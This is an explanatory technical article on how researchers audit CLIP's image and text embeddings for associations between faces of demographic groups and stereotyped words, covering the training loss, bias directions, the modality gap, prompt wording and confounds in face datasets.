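# Mapping CLIP image embeddings onto demographic attributes and stereotyped words

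## What CLIP is and what an association audit asks

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in January 2021. The name now also covers models that many other groups have trained in the same way. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a phrase. Training makes the two lists similar when the picture and the phrase belong together. Since the lists have the same length, anyone can compare any picture with any phrase, even a person's face with a word for something that a face can't show.

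An association audit tests whether CLIP places faces from some demographic groups closer than others to a stereotyped word. The auditor starts with face photographs that include equal numbers of men and women and of several racial groups, then finds the hundred faces CLIP places nearest to "a photo of a terrorist" and the hundred nearest to "a photo of a CEO". A cropped face shows neither a crime nor a job, so no group should dominate either hundred. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports this test for 374 words on FairFace, a public collection of 108,501 face photographs designed for balance across race and gender. The faces nearest to "terrorist" were mostly those of Middle Eastern men.

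### Two encoders and one space

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the open web. They searched for texts containing any of 500,000 queries, a list built up from the words that occur at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and took up to 20,000 pairs per query. Nobody labelled the images for training, so the only supervision was the text people had already put next to them.

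The image encoder is a convolutional network or a vision transformer, depending on the version. The text encoder is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Each encoder ends in a linear map to a shared space of 512 to 1,024 dimensions, and the resulting vector is the embedding of the image or phrase. CLIP scales every embedding to length one, so only its direction matters. The natural measure of similarity is then the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length one, the cosine equals the dot product, which is found by multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding the results.

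Nothing so far makes the cosine mean anything. The training objective does that. At each step the networks receive a batch of 32,768 pairs, which allows about a billion possible pairings of picture and caption, of which 32,768 are real. Training raises the cosine of the real pairings and lowers the cosine of the rest. For image i, the probability that the model gives to caption j is

p(caption j | image i) = exp(s · cos(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(s · cos(i, k))

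where the sum runs over all captions in the batch and s is a scale that the model learns along with everything else. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the true caption, averaged with the same quantity computed the other way round, for picking the true image given a caption.

CLIP's training loss makes cosines meaningful only in comparison with one another, since adding the same constant to every similarity in the batch would leave the loss unchanged. An auditor therefore can't interpret a cosine of 0.25 between a face and "a photo of a criminal" by itself, but can learn something from whether one face has a higher cosine than another. Even small differences matter. Radford and colleagues capped the scale s at 100, and at that cap a cosine difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds of a match by about 2.7.

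### How a caption habit becomes a distance

Suppose the word "militant" appears on the web beside pictures of bearded men more often than expected by chance. When a batch contains one such caption, CLIP is trained to pick out its picture from 32,767 others. A rifle or a uniform may be the best evidence, but the beard also helps a little, and training strengthens any feature that improves the odds of a correct match. Over many batches, the embedding of "militant" and the embeddings of bearded men move closer together. An auditor can later measure some of that closeness using a picture of a bearded face with no rifle.

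There is an idealised version of this story that makes it exact. For a model flexible enough to fit its data perfectly, the loss is lowest when the scaled similarity equals, up to a constant,

log [ P(image, caption) / (P(image) · P(caption)) ]

that is, the logarithm of how many times more often the picture and the caption occur together than they would if someone had dealt out captions at random. Real encoders only approximate this. Still, it shows that disproportion, and not raw frequency, is what turns into geometry. A kind of picture that turns up beside a word three times as often as expected gains log 3, or about 1.1, on the scaled score. At the maximum scale that is a cosine difference of 0.011.

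OpenAI never released CLIP's training pairs, so the evidence on how disproportionate real captions are comes from LAION-400M, a public collection of similar size that others have used to train open versions of CLIP. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) detected the people in every picture and used classifiers to label their perceived gender and race. They then selected the pictures whose captions contain any of 63 crime-related words. Men's share of these pictures was 57% higher than their share of the whole collection. The share was 51% higher for people perceived as Black and 206% higher, or about three times as large, for people perceived as Middle Eastern. It was 22% lower for people perceived as White and for people perceived as East Asian.

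The same study tested whether such habits reach the embeddings. For each of 2,261 social categories ("sailor", "client", "homeowner"), it compared the share of women among the pictures captioned with the word with how much nearer the word lies to pictures of women than to pictures of men in a CLIP model trained on that collection. A linear fit explained between 57% and 71% of the variance, depending on which pictures stood for women and men. Girrbach and colleagues summarise this as 60–70% of CLIP's gender bias being linearly predictable from the data. The figure describes how well captions predict differences from word to word. It does not establish that captions cause that share of the bias, since nobody retrained CLIP on altered captions. For race, the results were inconclusive because too few of the words occurred with pictures of non-white people. So for "terrorist", the best-known example,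 the study shows that the captions are skewed but not that the skew carries over to the embeddings.

### Search and labelling

People use CLIP's similarities in two ordinary ways, and auditors have turned both into measurements.

Image search is simpler. The system embeds the query, computes its cosine similarity with the embedding of every stored image, and returns the images in descending order of similarity. Hamidieh and colleagues' audit is an image search over FairFace limited to the top 100 results.

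To label a picture, the user writes down some candidate labels, the system embeds each of them, and the picture receives the label whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to its own. Machine-learning researchers call this zero-shot classification, because the user supplies no training examples for the task. Radford and colleagues found that a single word makes a poor label, because few texts in the training data are one word long and a word alone can be ambiguous. ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs, has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds. They therefore put the word into a prompt template, "A photo of a {label}.", which improved accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3%. Audits have since adopted prompt templates too.

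A search ranks faces by their similarity to one phrase, while labelling gives each face the phrase most similar to it. Both use the same cosines, but their results can differ greatly. If every face from one group were slightly nearer to "criminal" than every face from any other group, but all faces were nearer still to "man" or "woman", a search for "criminal" would return only faces from that group. A labelling test with those three labels would find no disparity, because no face would be labelled "criminal".

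Both uses always return a result. There are always a hundred nearest faces to a word, and some label always scores highest. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) stresses that any developer can make up a class and the model will return a result for it. Because some faces must be nearest to "terrorist", only the make-up of that group can be a finding, not the presence of a particular face.

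### Bias as a departure from parity

Hamidieh and colleagues define bias as a disproportionate association between a word and one demographic group compared with others. They infer no bias for a word if its top hundred faces divide evenly among the groups. With FairFace's seven racial categories and two genders, that means about seven faces from each of fourteen groups.

This standard does not adjust for real-world differences between groups. In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) judge bias against a "statistically neutral standard". They count it as gender bias if "CEO" lies nearer to images of men than of women, while noting that large American firms have more male than female CEOs.

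The two standards differ widely. *A record 34 women now run Fortune Global 500 companies* (Hinchliffe, 2026) reports that women are 6.8% of the chief executives of the world's largest companies. If a search for "a photo of a CEO" over a balanced set returned 75 men and 25 women, the result would lean towards men by 25 points against parity but towards women by 18 points against the Global 500. It would also nearly match the training text, since Hamidieh and colleagues counted 74.2% of the LAION-400M captions that contain "ceo" and a gendered pronoun as male.

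One reason to prefer parity is that little else can be computed. *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Lee, Bang et al., 2023) sets out the usual fairness criteria. Demographic parity requires only that each group receive the positive outcome at the same rate. Alternatives such as equality of odds compare error rates, which requires knowing the right answer for each person. Those answers are missing for a set of anonymous faces, since nobody knows which of the people run companies. The frequency standard also needs a reference population, and the share of men among heads of giant corporations differs from their share among owners of small firms. For "terrorist", the frequency standard fails completely. Almost nobody in any group is one, so even perfect knowledge of group frequencies would give no reason to pick out a face.

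Lee and colleagues also report the standard objection that demographic parity rules out the best predictor whenever the outcome really does vary by group. In an audit of faces, this objection applies to some words but not others. A search for "a photo of a bearded person" should return men, and that result would not be a stereotype. Parity is a sensible measure only for words that describe traits a face cannot show. The list that Hamidieh and colleagues used contains such words, including "terrorist" and "CEO", but it also contains "old", for which an uneven result could reflect real age differences between the groups in the photographs.

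The earlier research on word vectors, from which these audits descend, had the same ambiguity. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) measured how much closer each of 50 occupation words lay to female terms than to male ones. The result correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those occupations in the United States, so it could be read as a bias or as a fact. They called every such regularity a bias and kept "prejudice" for the harmful ones, which they argued can be identified only by their consequences. A parity score cannot make that distinction because it measures only the departure from equality, not whether the departure is accurate, harmful, or both.

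### Where the method came from

Association audits descend from the Implicit Association Test, a psychological experiment that Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. People sort words as fast as they can, and they are faster when flower names and pleasant words require the same response than when insect names and pleasant words do. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan replaced reaction time with cosine similarity between word vectors. The paper appeared in *Science* and is the final version of a 2016 preprint.

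The Word Embedding Association Test takes two sets of target words and two sets of attribute words, and measures how much the target sets differ in their association with one attribute set over the other. In vectors computed from 840 billion words of web text, flowers were more closely associated with pleasant words than insects were, with an effect size of 1.50 out of a maximum of 2. The human experiment gave 1.35. As the preprint notes, the two figures shouldn't be compared, because the human effect size describes variation among people and the vector effect size describes variation among words.

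Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, applied the test to images. They examined two networks trained only on images, so they had to use pictures to represent even attributes like "pleasant". Of 15 associations known from earlier research, 8 were significant in the same direction as in humans, and the other 7 came from human tests with few picture stimuli. Steed and Caliskan also stated an assumption that every later audit shares, which is that the pictures represent the intended concepts well. If they don't, a positive result shows only an association between those particular sets of pictures.

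CLIP removed half of that difficulty because the attribute can now be a phrase, but a few thousand photographs still have to stand for "women" or "Middle Eastern people". OpenAI's audit used labelling instead of an association test. The auditors had CLIP label 10,000 FairFace images from a list that combined demographic labels with words such as "criminal" and "animal", then counted how often each group received those words. Radford and colleagues included this audit in the CLIP paper, and Agarwal and colleagues also published it separately. Hamidieh and colleagues later combined the older association-test formula with image search.

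### The steps of an audit

Details vary a good deal from one audit to the next, but the order of work is fairly stable.

1. The auditor chooses the words and a prompt template. Hamidieh and colleagues wrote "a photo of a/an [adjective] person" for adjectives and "a photo of a/an [noun]" for professions.
2. The auditor chooses the probe images, the labelled pictures of people that will stand for each group. The labels usually record perceived gender and race, which annotators or classifiers assign from appearance and which may differ from how the person identifies.
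3. Both encoders run, and every phrase and face becomes an embedding of length one. Some auditors also build a direction at this point, for instance by subtracting the embedding of "woman" from that of "man".
4. The auditor computes the cosine between each phrase and each face, or the projection of each embedding on the direction.
5. An association score condenses these thousands of numbers. It may be the difference between two group averages divided by a standard deviation, or a group's share of the top hundred.
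6. The auditor checks the score: how large a gap chance alone would produce, whether another template gives the same answer, and whether one group simply smiles more in the photographs.
7. The auditor interprets what is left. A gap that survives the checks is a fact about embeddings, and whether a search engine or classifier built on them treats people differently takes a separate test of that system.

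## Turning words and groups into directions

To measure whether CLIP associates "CEO" more with men than with women, an auditor needs one vector for "CEO" and another for the difference between men and women. The word's vector is usually the embedding of a prompt. The gender vector could be the embedding of "a photo of a man" minus that of "a photo of a woman", or the average embedding of many photographs of men minus the average for photographs of women. These two gender vectors differ, so a word may fall on the male side of one and the female side of the other.

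### Four constructions

In the table, t(…) is the embedding of a prompt, and m_A and m_B are the average embeddings of the images of groups A and B.

| Direction | Formula | What the auditor supplies | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt vector | t("a photo of a CEO") | One prompt | Carries everything in the prompt, including "photo", and has no built-in contrast |
| Prompt difference | t("a photo of a man") − t("a photo of a woman"), or one list's average minus another's | Two prompts or two lists | The poles may differ in more than the attribute, or may not be opposites in CLIP's space |
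| Difference of group averages | m_A − m_B | Labelled images of both groups | Includes any smile, pose or lighting that differs on average between the groups |
| Classifier normal | w, where w·x + b is the linear classifier that best separates A from B | Labelled images and training settings | Gives weight to unrelated features if they help to separate the groups |

A prompt vector is the easiest direction to build. Hamidieh and colleagues make one for each of their words and compare it with every face. A single cosine similarity means little by itself, so they then take the word's average similarity to the faces of one group and subtract its average similarity to all the other faces.

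A direction can be defined as the difference between two contrasting prompts. Girrbach and colleagues describe an audit of 43 CLIP models that scored each face by its similarity to a trait such as "trustworthy" minus its similarity to the opposite trait. The subtraction removes much of what the two prompts share, such as "a photo of", but the method requires traits that are opposites in CLIP's space. Hausladen and colleagues chose an association test that needs no opposing pairs, because nobody had confirmed that words people treat as antonyms are also antonyms in that space.

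The difference of group averages defines a direction using examples instead of words. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks call this kind of direction a "concept activation vector", which runs from examples without a concept to examples with it. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) describes a variant that runs from the average of all images to the average of the images with the concept. With only two groups, the average of all images lies on the line between the two group averages, so this variant points the same way and differs only in length.

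A classifier normal solves a different problem from the difference of averages. Suppose embeddings had only two coordinates. The first is +1 for men and −1 for women, plus the photograph's brightness. The second is just the brightness, which averages zero in both groups. The difference of averages is (2, 0), which reflects only gender. The best classifier has weights proportional to (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels the brightness and leaves exactly +1 or −1. This classifier separates the groups perfectly, but its normal is a bad direction for measuring words. A text embedding (0, 1), standing for "brightly lit", scores zero on the difference of averages but falls on the female side of the classifier normal.

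Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues showed in *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) that this happens in real networks. They added known concepts to sets of images, such as a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma photographs in a skin cancer collection, or extra brightness in a fifth of the hand X-rays from one age group. Because they could produce each picture with and without the concept, they knew the true direction. In every convolutional layer of the network they tested, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction than the classifier normal was, although the classifier normal separated the images better. The classifier normal also depended on how strongly they regularised the training.

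These were ordinary image classifiers, not CLIP, and a printed timestamp is a much cleaner concept than gender, but the same reasoning applies. An auditor who wants to know whether an embedding reveals gender should train a classifier. To measure the association between gender and a word, the difference of averages is safer. Neither method corrects for other differences between the groups. If the women in the probe images smile more than the men, for example, smiling can enter both vectors.

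### Nearness and projection are one measurement

Some audits report that a word lies nearer to one group's faces, and others that it projects onto one side of a gender direction. For the difference of group averages, these are the same result. Let t be the embedding of a word's prompt, and let every embedding have length one, so that cosines are dot products. The word's average similarity to group A is the average of t·a over the images a in A. Since the dot product is linear, this equals t·m_A. Therefore

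(average of t·a over A) − (average of t·b over B) = t·m_A − t·m_B = t·(m_A − m_B)

The projection of t on the direction is this number divided by the length of m_A − m_B. That length is the same for every word, so the two methods rank all words identically. Reporting both therefore provides no more evidence than reporting one. Rozado (2019), in *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, calls the two approaches "algebraically similar", but in this case they differ only by a constant factor.

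The length of the difference between two group averages matters when comparing different pairs of groups. If the averages for men and women are 0.3 apart and those for two racial groups are 0.2 apart, a projection of 0.1 corresponds to a similarity difference of 0.03 for gender and 0.02 for race. Comparisons of raw similarity differences across attributes or models therefore partly reflect how far apart the group averages are.

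The identity also holds when the roles are swapped, with one image and two prompts. For example, the image could be at (0.8, 0.6), prompt A at (1, 0) and prompt B at (0.6, 0.8), all of length one.

- The image's similarity to A is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80.
- Its similarity to B is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.
- The similarity difference is 0.80 − 0.96 = −0.16.
- The direction A − B is (0.4, −0.8), with length √0.8, or about 0.894.
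- The image's dot product with that direction is 0.32 − 0.48 = −0.16, and dividing by 0.894 gives a projection of about −0.18.

The identity no longer holds after small changes in procedure. The average of many different unit vectors is shorter than one, and more varied groups have shorter averages. If the auditor rescales both group averages to length one before subtracting, the direction therefore changes slightly. Standardised scores divide each word's difference by its own standard deviation, which can reorder the words. The identity also does not apply to classifier normals, because projections onto them are not differences in average similarity.

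### The modality gap

CLIP places images and texts in separate regions, unlike the worked example, which puts them in the same region of the plane. Researchers call the offset between the regions the modality gap. *Mind the Gap* (2022) measured a distance of 0.82 between the centres of CLIP's image and text embeddings, on a sphere where no two points can be more than 2 apart. In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) examined 23 combinations of model and dataset, covering CLIP and a related model, SigLIP. They found that a single direction accounted for between 94.4% and 99.9% of the squared distance between the two centres, and that an embedding's position along it separated images from texts without error.

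Matching pairs stay far apart after training because CLIP's loss depends only on comparisons, so a caption need only be nearer to its own picture than to the others. If all pictures sit at the same offset from all captions, closing the gap would barely lower the loss. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*. They assume that the two encoders' outputs start as two tight, well-separated clusters, as they do in freshly initialised CLIP models. Training first shrinks each cluster's spread along the line between them, then aligns the clusters in all other directions, so the gap survives at right angles to the variation within each modality. Researchers still dispute the cause of the gap. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews experiments that point to initialisation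 and others that rule it out.

For an audit, what matters is where the offset enters the score. Let d be a text direction such as t("man") − t("woman"), let x be an image, and let c be the average of all image embeddings. Then

x·d = c·d + (x − c)·d

The term c·d is the same for every image, so it cancels when the auditor subtracts one image's score from another's, or one group's average from another's, but it remains in the score of a single image. The image in the worked example scored −0.16, which is on B's side of zero, but if the average image scores −0.20 on the same direction, this one is 0.04 closer to A than the average image. A second image at −0.26 would be 0.10 below the first whatever the value of c·d. So the sign of a single face's projection on a text direction means little, and an auditor should not count the faces with positive scores as "male".

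The offset favours some prompts over others, so it can affect the labels of single images. If the gap were exactly at right angles to all differences between texts, as in the idealised result of Chowers and colleagues, moving the images along it would change every prompt's score by the same amount, and no label would change. Sharma and Saxena tested this by subtracting the average image's position along the gap direction from every image and labelling the images again. About 27% of the labels changed, so the right angle is only approximate. Accuracy fell only from 60.7% to 58.7%, because 7.8% of the images went from right to wrong and 5.8% went from wrong to right.

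The simplest correction is to subtract the average score of all the probe images from each image's score. A score of zero then corresponds to the average face in the set, and the differences between groups stay the same. Some researchers instead subtract each modality's average embedding from its embeddings and rescale the results to length one. This raised labelling accuracy by 2.5 points in Sharma and Saxena's tests, but the rescaling changes the cosines, so scores from before and after are not comparable.

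CLIP's image and text embeddings also differ in ways that a constant offset can't explain. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, ran six standard association tests separately on each. In the test that pairs gender with science, the text association was large, significant and negative, while the image association was small, positive and not significant. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, broke CLIP's embeddings down into separate features and found that some respond mainly to images and others mainly to text. When they deleted the image features, the average probability of the correct gender for a picture fell from 0.834 to 0.785, compared with 0.828 when they deleted the text features and 0.815 when they deleted random ones. For captions, only deleting the text features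 had much effect. These effects are modest, but like Zhang and colleagues' result, they indicate that a gender direction built from prompts rests partly on different features from one built from photographs, so an audit that uses only one direction measures gender only as it appears in that medium.

### Choosing the words of the prompt

Every text direction depends on the wording of its prompts. Chowers and colleagues give an example in which CLIP correctly labels a picture as a dog when the choices are "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a frog", but labels it as a frog when they are "photograph of the dog" and "photograph of the frog". Across a whole benchmark, changing the template can reduce a model's accuracy by more than 6%. Bias scores also vary with wording, at least in language models. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*,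 reworded the templates of existing bias tests without changing their meaning. The measured bias fell by as much as 81% in one task and rose by as much as 162% in another. Lee and colleagues list the same sensitivity as an open problem for models that combine images and text.

The usual remedy is to average over several templates. Hausladen and colleagues use four for each adjective. Two mention a photo, and one of these adds that it is cropped to the face. The other two describe only the person.

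Because the dot product is linear, averaging a face's similarities to four prompts gives the same number as one dot product with the average of the four embeddings. If the auditor then rescales that average to length one, this scales up the scores more for words whose embeddings vary more across templates, because their average was shorter. Averaging makes a score steadier but hides differences between templates, so a word that leans towards men under two templates and towards women under the other two can score zero.

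Hausladen and colleagues represent warmth by six adjectives, including "friendly", "honest" and "sincere", so that the result doesn't depend on the quirks of any one word. This works well in word vectors. Rozado built directions from lists of words and deleted a random quarter of each list, 500 times, with almost no effect on the results. Deleting three quarters often weakened the associations but seldom reversed them. A direction built on one pair of prompts can't be expected to be as stable. Synonyms also help only if they share the intended meaning. A list that mixes "assertive" with "aggressive" averages two different associations.

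Ambiguous words are harder to fix by averaging, because all the templates may leave the same ambiguity. For example, the noun template of Hamidieh and colleagues adds nothing after the noun, and one of their occupations is "porter". A photo of a porter may show a glass of dark beer or someone carrying luggage, and the template doesn't exclude the beer. Adding "a person who works as a porter" would settle the meaning, but few people would write that under a picture.

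A prompt's score also includes a part that has nothing to do with the tested word. Even "a photo of a person" lies nearer to some groups' faces than to others'. For this reason Hausladen and colleagues subtract the neutral prompt and score each face x by

x·[t("a photo of a friendly person") − t("a photo of a person")]

A prompt difference can use the template without the adjective as its second pole. For any two groups, subtracting this prompt changes every word's group difference by the same amount, (m_A − m_B)·t("a photo of a person"), as long as the template stays the same. The words keep their order from most male to most female, but the zero point moves, so a word that leaned slightly towards men may now lean towards women. "Friendly leans female" then means that "friendly" is closer to the female end than "person" is.

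"Person" may not be a neutral zero point. Hausladen and colleagues also compared the neutral prompt with prompts that name a race. For 54% of the White faces in FairFace, "a photo of a person" scored higher than "a photo of a white person". The corresponding figure was about 4% for both Black and Asian faces. This could be because "person" lies close to White faces, or because "white person" lies unusually far from them, since people seldom write in a caption that someone is white. The percentages are consistent with both explanations. If "person" does lean towards White faces, then after it is subtracted, a word will count as neutral only if it leans towards them just as much.

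### Why race needs several directions

Datasets usually record gender as two categories, and two group averages define one line. FairFace has seven racial categories, whose averages generally differ along six independent directions, so they don't fit on a single line.

If an auditor uses only Black and White faces and takes the difference of their averages, every other face still gets a score on this direction, but the score only measures which of the two averages the face is nearer to. Suppose three group averages form an equilateral triangle, with Black and White at the ends of the base and Middle Eastern at the top. The top corner projects onto the middle of the base, so a word that points straight at the Middle Eastern average scores zero, the same as a word with no racial association. An audit of "terrorist" on this axis could therefore miss the word's association with Middle Eastern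 faces, which is the best-known association in the literature.

There are several ways out:

1. The auditor can build a direction for every pair of groups. With seven groups that means 21 directions, each easy to interpret but far from independent.
2. The auditor can set each group against all the others together, as Hamidieh and colleagues do. This gives seven directions and one score per group. The scores depend on who the others are, however: in a set with many White faces, "the rest" is mostly White. They also move together, since a word very close to Middle Eastern faces raises the average of "the rest" for every other group and so lowers all their scores.
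3. The auditor can keep the whole six-dimensional subspace and measure the length of the word's shadow in it, which is the square root of the sum of its squared projections on six perpendicular directions. The length shows how strongly the word sorts faces by race, and the position of the shadow shows which groups it favours. A length can't be negative, so even a random word scores above zero, and the auditor needs a set of unrelated words for comparison.

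A gender direction averaged over all races may not match the difference between Black men and Black women. Auditors who care about such groups can compute a separate average embedding for each combination of race and gender, which makes fourteen averages for FairFace.

### Cultural axes and Text2Concept

Sociologists had already done much of this with word vectors. In *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) built a gender axis by averaging the differences between word pairs such as man − woman, he − she and him − her. They built class and race axes the same way, then projected words for sports, foods, jobs and music onto each axis. They scaled the word vectors to length one, so the projection ranks words in the same order as cosine similarity with the axis.

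They also checked the axes against people's ratings, which audits of CLIP could do too. In a survey, 398 Americans rated 59 items from 0 to 100, for instance on how masculine or feminine a steak is. Across four sets of word vectors, the projections correlated with the average ratings at 0.78 to 0.90 for gender, 0.40 to 0.60 for class and 0.17 to 0.70 for race. Axes averaged from six to ten word pairs matched the survey better than any single pair. The race axis ran only from black to white, and they acknowledge in a footnote that race is multidimensional and that pairs such as Hispanic and white would capture other relations. The wide range for race shows that a direction labeled with an attribute can still measure it poorly.

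A high correlation shows that an axis captures people's associations, which may be false. Black musicians in Detroit helped create techno in the 1980s, yet techno fell towards the white end of the axis in both the survey and the word vectors.

With word vectors, the poles and the tested words come from the same text model, so there is no modality gap. An auditor can use exactly the same method in CLIP by projecting the embedding of "nurse" onto t("man") − t("woman"), but this tests only the text encoder. To learn about images, the auditor has to use image embeddings for one side of the comparison.

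Text directions can also be used with vision models trained without text. In *Text2Concept*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues passed the same ImageNet pictures through CLIP and through vision models trained only on images. For each model, they fitted a linear layer that predicts CLIP's embedding of a picture from that model's representation of it. The CLIP embedding of any phrase, averaged over many templates, then works as a direction for the other model too. With this method, models trained without labels sorted pictures into 17 broad categories with 85% accuracy. For 28 visual attributes in another dataset, similarity to the attribute's text direction ranked pictures that had the attribute above pictures that lacked it about 80% of the time.

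Connecting a vision model that has no text encoder to CLIP's through a linear layer would let an auditor test whether the model places some groups' faces nearer to "criminal". The source of any association would be hard to identify. It could come from the vision model, from CLIP's text encoder, which supplies the word's embedding, or from the linear layer, which learned its mapping from ImageNet rather than from a balanced set of faces.

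## Choosing the face images and controlling what differs between them

An association score compares groups of photographs, so it reflects any average difference between them, including differences unrelated to race or gender. Changing the photographs can even reverse a conclusion. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, tested the same CLIP models on two sets and measured how unevenly crime-related labels fell on racial groups. On FairFace, the average relative gap between two groups was 5.28 for OpenAI's larger model and 1.81 for the smaller one. On PATA, a set of photographs of people in everyday scenes, it was 1.54 for the larger model and 3.59 for the smaller. Which model looks worse therefore depends on the set, and an auditor using only one set would not see this. Some of the reversal may be noise, because relative gaps vary widely when few faces receive a label.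 The two sets also use different racial categories.

### Four sets of faces

| Set | Images | Labels | What the pictures show | Main use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FairFace | 108,501 photographs | Seven races, two genders, nine age bands | Cropped faces | Searches and labelling tests on a racially balanced set |
| UTKFace | 23,708 photographs | Five race groups, two genders, age in years | Cropped faces | A second set to compare with FairFace |
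| PATA | 4,934 photographs | Five races, two genders, two age groups | People in 24 kinds of scene | Testing flattering and offensive captions in context |
| CausalFace | 18,000 generated images | Three races, two genders, and levels of age, smiling, lighting and pose | Faces of people who don't exist | Experiments that change one feature at a time |

Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) took most of the pictures in *FairFace* from a public collection of Flickr photographs. To keep White faces from dominating, they estimated the racial make-up of each country's photographs and adjusted how many they drew from each. Once they had enough White faces, they stopped sampling from the United States and Europe. This balanced the races but tied race to geography, so any difference between countries in cameras, weather, dress or posing habits can become a difference between racial groups. *Exploring Vision Language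 Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) merged FairFace's age bands into five and found the set imbalanced across race and age.

Some of the faces in UTKFace came from web searches, and Kärkkäinen and Joo warn that a query such as "Asian boy" may return stereotypical faces or celebrities. This matters especially for research on stereotypes, because the photographs used to test CLIP's associations would then partly reflect the search engine's associations.

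Seth, Hemani and Agarwal (2023) built the PATA dataset in *DeAR* because a cropped face contains no evidence for or against a caption. In their example, a model mistakes someone drinking water for someone drinking alcohol, which becomes offensive if it happens only with one group. Showing the whole scene makes such mistakes visible, but it also adds objects and backgrounds that can differ between groups.

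### What a cropped face still contains

Hamidieh and colleagues chose FairFace to avoid that last problem. They argue that because each picture shows only a face, any association with a word "should be exclusively explained by the biases inherent to the model itself".

A tight crop removes most of the objects and background that can indicate a person's gender. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict gender from one feature at a time in four sets of uncropped photographs. Classifiers given only a list of the objects in the picture were correct 71% to 81% of the time, and those given only the background, without the person, were correct 58% to 66% of the time. When the researchers blacked out a random tenth of the objects, the gender skew in one CLIP model's search results changed by an average of 16.6%. Black boxes also make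 a photograph look odd, so objects may not account for all of that change.

But it leaves differences in expression, age, beards, make-up, glasses, headscarves, hairstyle, the angle of the head and the lighting. Image quality also varies. FairFace accepts faces as small as 50 by 50 pixels and stores its images at 224 by 224, so some faces reach CLIP enlarged and blurred.

Hamidieh and colleagues are right that photographs can't produce an association by themselves. If CLIP ignored smiles, a difference in smiling between groups wouldn't change their scores. Every gap therefore reflects something CLIP has learned, but that may only be that smiling people look friendly, which isn't a bias about race. To attribute the gap to race, an auditor needs groups that match on every other feature CLIP responds to. FairFace's labels can't show that groups match in this way because they don't cover expression,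 headwear or lighting.

### Changing one feature at a time

Hausladen and colleagues avoided the problem by using generated faces from *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) had created these to test face recognition systems, using a generator that turns a list of numbers into a realistic face. They sampled 100,000 faces, had a classifier label each one's race and gender, and found the directions in the generator's space that separate the labels. Moving a starting face along these directions gives Black, East Asian and White versions of it, each as a man and as a woman. From 1,000 starting faces, an annotator kept 300 whose versions looked realistic and fitted the intended groups, and an algorithm then picked 100 with varied face shapes.

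Hausladen and colleagues named the set CausalFace and used 30 images of each version: the original, nine with a different age, nine with a different expression, seven with different lighting and four with a different head angle. That makes 100 × 6 × 30 = 18,000 images. Because only one of these four features changes at a time, the set can show how CLIP responds to a change in age or to a smile, but not how it responds to both together.

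They scored every image against adjectives from social psychology, which they grouped into eight traits such as warmth, competence and high or low status. Then, 1,000 times for each trait, they drew a pair of images that differed in only one feature and recorded the difference between their scores. The largest differences came from replacing one person with another of the same race and gender. Smiling changed scores more than age did. The effects of lighting and age did not differ significantly (p = 0.06).

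Differences between individuals are the least worrying of these for an audit, because they largely average out over thousands of faces. But if one group smiles more than another, adding photographs from the same source won't remove the resulting gap, and will only make the estimate of that misleading gap more precise.

Smiling and lighting also affect scores differently. As a face went from a frown to a smile, its scores for high-status words rose and its scores for low-status words fell (correlation −0.99). When the lighting changed, scores for opposed traits rose and fell together (average correlation 0.93). Scores were highest for evenly lit faces and lowest for faces lit from below. Head angle had a similar effect (correlation 0.79). Hausladen and colleagues conclude that lighting and pose affect how legible a face is to CLIP. An auditor who tests only "friendly" could mistake the effect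 of bad lighting for a stereotype, but testing "unfriendly" as well would show both scores falling.

Hirota and colleagues, by contrast, found that changing the brightness of photographs had little effect on measured gender bias. The two results are compatible because a feature confounds a comparison only if it both affects the score and differs between the groups. In three of their four sets of photographs, lighting barely differed between men and women. Brightening every photograph can change all the scores without changing the gap between the groups.

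The most extreme patterns involved Black women. When frowning, they had the lowest score of the six groups on every trait except low status. Smiling raised their scores more steeply than any other group's on four traits, including warmth and competence, and the most-smiling Black women had the highest competence scores of any group. Black women's competence scores also fell sharply with age, while White women's fell less and men's stayed roughly constant.

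Those age patterns are far less clear in FairFace and UTKFace. Hausladen and colleagues think that uncontrolled expressions, poses and lighting hide them in real photographs. That could be right, but the generator might also have created the patterns, for instance if making a Black woman's face older changes something else about it. They checked that CausalFace resembles photographs overall. The effect size between Asian and Black faces, averaged over all traits, was 0.68 in CausalFace, 0.64 in FairFace and 0.60 in UTKFace. The similar averages are reassuring, but they don't show that the age curve for any one group is accurate.

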